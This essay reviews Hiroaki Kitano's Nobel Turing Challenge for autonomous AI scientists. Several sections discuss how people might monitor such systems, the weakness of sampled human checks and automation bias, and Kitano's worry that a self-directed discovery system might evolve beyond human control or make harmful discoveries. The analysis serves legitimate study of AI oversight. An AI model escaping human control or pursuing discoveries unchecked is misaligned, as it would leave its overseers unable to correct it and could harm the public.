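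If one person can do twenty analyses a day, it would take fifty people to repeat the machine's daily thousand. Checking an analysis is often quicker than doing it, so a smaller team might be enough, and monitors could also check a sample. But one person who checked twenty random analyses a day would have only a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular dangerous result.

People could probably keep track of what an AI Scientist does, because some forms of monitoring do not depend on understanding its results. An institution can cap spending, block orders for dangerous microbes or require approval for certain experiments, and software can enforce much of this at the machine's own speed. Recognising when the AI has learned something dangerous is much harder because of Kitano's horizon problem. If nobody can tell how important a discovery is until several more have followed, nobody can reliably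 tell how dangerous it is either.

Kitano also expects most institutions to monitor their systems because large-scale experiments may be expensive. But his plan requires low operating costs, so its success would weaken this reason for monitoring.

### Whether people must understand the results

In 2016 Kitano questioned whether people could interpret the finer categories he wanted machines to use. The companion paper gives the example of a category labelled "00101-00108". He doubted that people would keep using such a scheme, however accurate, if they had to interpret it and could not.

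Kitano wrote that a medical system that sorts patients into new disease subtypes must explain its classifications as well as make them accurately. He added that no existing technology combined very high accuracy with such explanations. His demand is sensible, because a system might learn to recognise a subtype from the brand of scanner that one hospital uses. It could then score well on that hospital's patients and fail everywhere else, and a doctor who saw only the score would have no warning.

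By 2021 Kitano had extended the demand to research. One module of the AI Scientist would build arguments for and against each hypothesis. It might find that the data are false or don't support the conclusion, that the claim holds only under narrower conditions, or that a rebuttal defeats the reasoning. These arguments "need to be understood by the human scientist". One method he suggests is qualitative simulation, which describes a system in terms such as rising, falling or crossing a threshold, much as people do when explaining how something works.

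Kitano also wants a science that need not resemble the human kind. In his 2016 English-language article, he wrote that machines need not make discoveries "as if by human scientists". Announcing the later paper, Sony AI (2021) described research indistinguishable in quality from that of the best human scientists, and also quoted Kitano's hope for an "alternative form" of science. These aims are compatible if the machine searches in its own way and then presents its evidence in terms people can follow.

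Accuracy and human understanding conflict when a discovery depends on concepts that people don't have. Kitano's slides, *Creating the Engine of Scientific Discovery*, depict scientific truth extending beyond the knowledge that people can discover. Explaining category 00101-00108 to a doctor in ordinary medical terms might leave out the detail that makes the category accurate. Kitano doesn't settle whether accuracy or understanding should take priority in such cases.

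Takahashi expects human and machine science to begin to diverge at level 4. A system that learns through particular laboratory robots would form its own concepts, and people might be unable to follow its explanations. Designers could slow this divergence by requiring the system to link every new concept to existing human knowledge. Nobody knows how much that would reduce performance, and if the reduction were large, developers who dropped the requirement would have an advantage. Kitano predicts that institutions without AI Scientists will no longer be competitive, which makes this worry more serious.

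Kitano partly answers this by arguing that scientists will adopt systems they can work with, so the ones that survive will be highly interactive. That seems likely for early assistants, but a drug company might well accept a system no one could explain if its drugs kept passing their trials.

At the 2023 National Academies workshop where Kitano spoke, the physicist Mario Krenn reported many cases of AI giving scientists insights or ideas. He had found none in which an AI gained new scientific understanding by itself and passed it on to people. Kitano's goal of explanation requires roughly that, so it was still distant.

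### Harm, dependence and loss of control

Kitano's warnings are brief. At the end of his 2016 article, he wrote that AI-driven discovery might make civilisation more robust or, through "extensive and excessive dependence on AI systems", more fragile. In the companion paper, he added that a system that keeps making discoveries by itself might evolve beyond human control, which he saw as a fundamental difference from earlier challenges such as chess and football. He still ended the paper by calling the project the most important in science that he could conceive of.

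In 2021 he warned that an AI Scientist could make discoveries harmful to people and the planet, and that the technology would ultimately affect "national security of the highest level". The military was already interested. Besides Coker's talk, the Office of Naval Research Global had partly supported Kitano's paper through a grant to the Alan Turing Institute.

Kitano writes that, besides human monitoring, strict ethical guidelines and enforcement "may be required" as AI systems become more autonomous. He told OIST that "the robots aren't going to take over", and predicted international regulation once people understood that the machines could make discoveries automatically. He does not specify who would write the rules, what research they would forbid or how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be difficult if, as he expects, some institutions run their systems in isolation with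 proprietary data.

Competition would make agreement even harder. If countries and companies believed, as Kitano does, that the first to succeed would gain an overwhelming advantage, they would have a strong reason to avoid any rule that slowed them down. Rules made only after the machines had been shown to work might also come too late to prevent the first harmful discovery.

In the 2016 companion paper, Kitano worried about a machine that develops beyond human control. In 2021 he worried mainly about the machine's owner: "What to discover fully depends on how the owner uses such capability." This claim is true of a problem solver, but it is hard to reconcile with an explorer, whose purpose is to find what its owner would never have thought of.

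He also gave people a more definite role, changing them from the machine's partners in 2016 to commanders and monitors who answered for the results by 2021. This makes it clearer whom to blame when something goes wrong, but the person responsible for a system can still lose control of it. Kitano may not have dropped the older worry entirely. His slides, from 2020 or later, end with a list of implications, the last of which is "Machines to evolve by itself?"

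## Kitano's position since large language models and research agents

Kitano made most of his case before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Large language models can now read papers, suggest hypotheses and write code to test them, and research agents link these steps together with little supervision, all of which his plan needs. Yet he doesn't mention language models in the remarks quoted from his recent talk and interview. A paper he signed with nineteen other scientists discusses them at length, but because it is a joint text, it doesn't show what he himself thinks.

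### The talk and the interview

Kitano's language about autonomy has hardly changed. *Creating the Engine for Scientific Discovery with AI*, a notice from the Swiss university EPFL for a lecture he gave in January 2025, describes an AI Scientist that makes important discoveries "with a high degree of autonomy", much as his 2021 paper did. Later that year he gave a talk called "Let AI Be a Scientist" at TED AI Vienna. Sony CSL announced the talk's release on TED's website on 26 January 2026.

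According to *AI as a Scientist*, an unsigned account of the talk, Kitano repeated his main argument from 2016, that an AI "can ask every question". He now says that over two million biomedical papers are published a year, where he used to say more than a million.

The figures in the same account do not support "every question". They are billions of hypotheses, millions of experiments and thousands of discoveries per cycle, or roughly one experiment for every thousand hypotheses. One experiment can sometimes test many hypotheses at once. Otherwise, something has to select the one hypothesis in a thousand to test, a choice scientists used to make by intuition. The account identifies experiments as the bottleneck. One response it describes is MANTA, an automated laboratory that Kitano's team set up at OIST to measure many kinds of molecules.

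Kitano comes closest to discussing language models when he says that AI's grand challenges can all be solved with "massive data, massive computing, and proper AI architecture". Language models have plenty of data and computing, but he does not say whether they have the proper architecture, a point several of his critics dispute.

The Observer interviewed Kitano in October 2025. Sony CSL's *Interview with Hiroaki Kitano Featured in The Observer* still gives 2050 as the target, so language models had not led him to bring the date forward. His definition of victory had become more specific, however. COINTURK FINANCE's *A.I. Scientists Could Win Future Nobel Prizes* quotes him as saying that if the Nobel committee made an internal rule to check whether a candidate was human or AI, "that would be our win". This is a weak test, because the committee could adopt such a rule after a hoax, before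 any machine had discovered anything.

Both accounts present AI as a collaborator rather than a replacement for scientists, but that wording is their writers', not Kitano's, and neither quotes him on risk. He remains interested in the subject, and a Milken Institute speaker biography lists him as a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures and of Japan's AI Strategy Council and AI Safety Institute. But he does not appear to have published anything of his own in 2026 on how autonomous an AI Scientist should be, and his fullest account of the dangers is still the brief one from 2021.

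### Graded autonomy

In February 2026, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues published *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*. Kitano is the nineteenth of its twenty authors and Ross King the last. The paper argues that how much a machine decides should depend on the field. It calls this position graded autonomy, in which machines may close the loop at their own speed while staying "anchored to human priorities, verifiable mechanisms, and domain-appropriate forms of understanding".

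Machines would act independently where data are plentiful and risks are low, and people would still interpret the results in other areas. The paper predicts that materials science and molecular biology, where experiments give quick feedback, will come close to total automation, while medicine and the social sciences will still depend on human judgement.

A field can give quick feedback and still be risky. In molecular biology, for example, a machine might learn how to make a virus more dangerous. Kitano's own programme includes work that suits unsupervised exploration and work that does not, since he wants to search exhaustively for molecular mechanisms and to find new categories of disease. A drug target found by an unsupervised laboratory becomes a medical question once somebody wants to give the drug to a patient. Zenil and colleagues ask who should decide which fields are safe for unsupervised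 exploration and who is responsible for the discoveries, but they answer neither question.

They also try to work out when human help is worth having. T<sub>H</sub> is the time people take over a research cycle, T<sub>M</sub> is the time a machine takes, and C<sub>int</sub> is the cost of coordinating them, which includes the time people need to understand the machine's results. The time for a mixed team is

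T<sub>H+M</sub> = T<sub>H</sub> + T<sub>M</sub> + C<sub>int</sub>

and the team outpaces both people and machines if this is less than the smaller of T<sub>H</sub> and T<sub>M</sub>. Taken literally, that can never happen, because a sum of positive numbers is always bigger than any one of them. If a project takes people 100 days and a machine 40, the formula gives the team at least 140.

The idea works if the two terms in the sum stand for each partner's share of the job. If people do 5 days of work, the machine does 20 and coordination takes 10, the team finishes in 35 days, sooner than the machine would alone. If coordination took 20 days because people needed that long to make sense of the results, the team would take 45 days and be slower than the machine alone. The useful part of the proposal is therefore the requirement to measure C<sub>int</sub>, the coordination term, which nobody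 has done for most of science.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that simply putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee speed or reliability. They cite a study of 140 radiologists in which AI assistance made some better at reading chest X-rays and others worse. In another study, experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from 82 percent to 45.5 percent when the AI gave them wrong suggestions.

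That is awkward for the human monitors Kitano described in 2021, and for the joint paper's proposal that people serve as an "epistemic checkpoint" where they can question or redirect the machine. Such a checkpoint is useful only if the person there can disagree. The radiologists could at least look at the image themselves, but someone checking a hypothesis built from concepts that no human shares would have less basis for disagreeing.

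The paper compares this future to how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen adopted strategies from the program AlphaZero because they won, without working out why. Scientists might likewise come to trust methods that work but that they can't explain. This is riskier in science than in chess, where a bad idea loses a game and is exposed within hours. A bad idea about a drug might go unnoticed for years.

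### Which AI for which science

Zenil and colleagues oppose using language models, or any other single method, for everything. Their table matches 34 fields with 19 kinds of AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, suits work such as materials synthesis, where rewards come late and laboratories can run many experiments. Methods that represent causes explicitly suit fields where researchers want a theory of how something works.

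Yet the column for language models has a tick in every row, including philosophy, so it doesn't help a researcher decide where to use them. The text describes a narrower role for them, mainly translating between people and formal or robotic systems. It also says that conventional neural networks are poorly suited to generating hypotheses, because training them on old hypotheses reinforces old biases. But the paper then cites an experiment in which a language model produced hypotheses worth testing. The model proposed drug combinations for breast cancer, people helped to test them in the laboratory, and the results went into the next round.

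### Model collapse and its counterpart in science

Model collapse can happen when developers train a model on the output of earlier models. Common patterns are more likely than rare ones to carry over, so each generation tends to produce less varied output than the last.

Kitano's example of three dissenting papers in a thousand shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes 1,000 new papers, each with a 0.3 percent chance of repeating the dissenting finding whether or not it is true, and the next model learns only from those papers. The first batch has a 5 percent chance of omitting the finding, and if it does, no later model can recover it. If the cycle continues long enough with no new data, the finding has a 99.7 percent chance of disappearing and a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in every paper.

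Zenil and colleagues fear a similar "epistemic collapse" in science, in which researchers rely on AI output that reflects earlier AI output, and inquiry becomes narrow and refers mainly to itself. They present this as a risk and do not measure it. As remedies, they propose combining language models with causal and symbolic methods, and giving AI systems robots to test ideas in the physical world.

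The robots seem the more important of the two, because experiments supply facts that don't come from a model. But they would help only if someone chose to repeat the three dissenting experiments, and a system guided by the bulk of the literature might never do so. Kitano's preference for unpromising questions is an advantage here, because deliberately searching where few papers exist is a fairly good defence against this kind of narrowing.

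### Changes since 2021

The joint position became more cautious between drafts. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier version of the paper, with the same twenty authors. In that version, people would guide the AI at first, and the AI would then "bootstrap itself" out of the human-led loop and explore "without human guidance". By 2026 the aim was "no longer to replace human reasoning, but to co-evolve with it".

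The shift is smaller than those phrases suggest. In 2023 Zenil and colleagues already wanted the whole cycle open to human intervention and thought scientists should decide case by case whether people had to understand the results. They mentioned model collapse only in passing, as a danger of training too much on the same data. The later version named the case-by-case approach and made model collapse one of its main reasons for caution.

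Compared with Kitano's 2021 paper, the main new idea is that autonomy varies by field. He had described AI advancing from tool to independent investigator, without proposing that it stop at different points in medicine and in materials science. The concern about machines learning from machine-written papers is also new, since the errors and fabrications he had long complained about in the literature were introduced by people.

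Kitano's own recent remarks differ from the 2021 paper only in emphasis. In the quoted parts of his talk, he leaves out the paper's admission that AI Scientists would have limited resources and returns to the bolder language of 2016, as one might expect in a short talk for a general audience.

Kitano signed the joint paper, which suggests that he accepts its general argument. His signature doesn't show that he would apply graded autonomy to his own laboratory, or that he thinks language models are the right starting point. It is also unclear whether he still worries about a machine that develops beyond human control, or whether he helped make the second version more cautious.

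### Doubts about autonomous AI scientists

Some researchers think an autonomous AI scientist is impossible or a bad idea. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of a Nature feature from October 2025, collects many of their objections, though its account of what AI can't do is now out of date. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues had tested 57 agents, which completed about 70 percent of individual research tasks but only 1 percent of projects from idea to final report.

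Figures like these can change quickly. An agent that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time finishes about 1 percent of projects with thirteen independent steps. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 88 percent. The low score in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to how long the problem would last.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected that AI systems know the world only through the data people give them, so they will struggle to ask fresh questions. He called talk of Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists hype. The feature's supporting example is a model that predicted a planet's orbit without learning the laws behind it. The criticism is fair for a system that learns only from existing data, but it has less force against Kitano's design, in which the machine runs its own experiments and so obtains data that nobody gave it. Even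 so, people would have built the instruments and decided what they measure.

Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California thought that an AI scientist would need to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning, and that language models were drawing attention away from such work. King partly agreed, saying of a language model, "It doesn't even know what it's doing is science." But he also said AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel prizes, though he didn't know whether that would take ten years or fifty. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 at the latest. Both men build such systems, which informs their confidence but also gives them a stake in the outcome.

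Two Nobel laureates raised doubts in Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* Stefan Hell said that someone would still have to understand when the AI was right, confirm the result in the laboratory and make its importance known. Walter Gilbert objected that models learn from papers whose results are sometimes wrong or invented. Kitano has made the same complaint as Gilbert since 2016. Hell's list is close to what Kitano requires a machine to do, but the two disagree about whether a machine ever could.

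The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett question whether anyone should want this. They warn that scientists who rely too much on AI may "produce more but understand less", and that AI could crowd out other approaches. Messeri adds that AI is taking over tasks that junior scientists learn from. This objection gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. It is also a problem for graded autonomy, which needs experts at the checkpoint who have learned to judge experiments.

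The joint paper's best reply is that climate change and antibiotic resistance require far more experiments than people can run. That is a good reason to automate experiments, but it doesn't show how the next generation of scientists would learn to check them.

### The Challenge at the end of 2026

In August 2026 King, one of the organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge, wrote that progress towards it was "ahead of schedule", although its only deadline is 2050 and Kitano's stages have no dates. King is stricter about what counts as success. The goal is to automate discoveries of Nobel quality, and an AI Scientist must combine scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and the revision of theories. A model that only makes good predictions does not qualify, and one that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify either. He thinks machines can already do the separate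 parts and the remaining problem is to integrate them.

AI has come furthest in mathematics, where it has now proved some of the most famous open conjectures. This comes close to Kitano's goal of autonomous discovery at scale. A proof also sets out the reasoning behind a result, as his goal of explanation requires. But people still supply most of the problems. These conjectures were famous because generations of mathematicians had judged them important, so the AI systems did not have to make that judgment.

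Laboratory science is further behind. Several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but Zitnik describes the full loop between hypothesis and experiment as "still often anecdotal". On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents built on its Claude model had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports the objection that the AI should not be called the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. For Kitano's purposes, it matters more who chose the question and whether the system can keep making discoveries. One finding does not show that it can, and the finding's importance may take years to judge. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Nature that a winning discovery must open a door to further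 understanding.

The Challenge has made the least progress on choosing questions. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to remain central to framing problems and taking responsibility for the results. King, though optimistic, writes that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".
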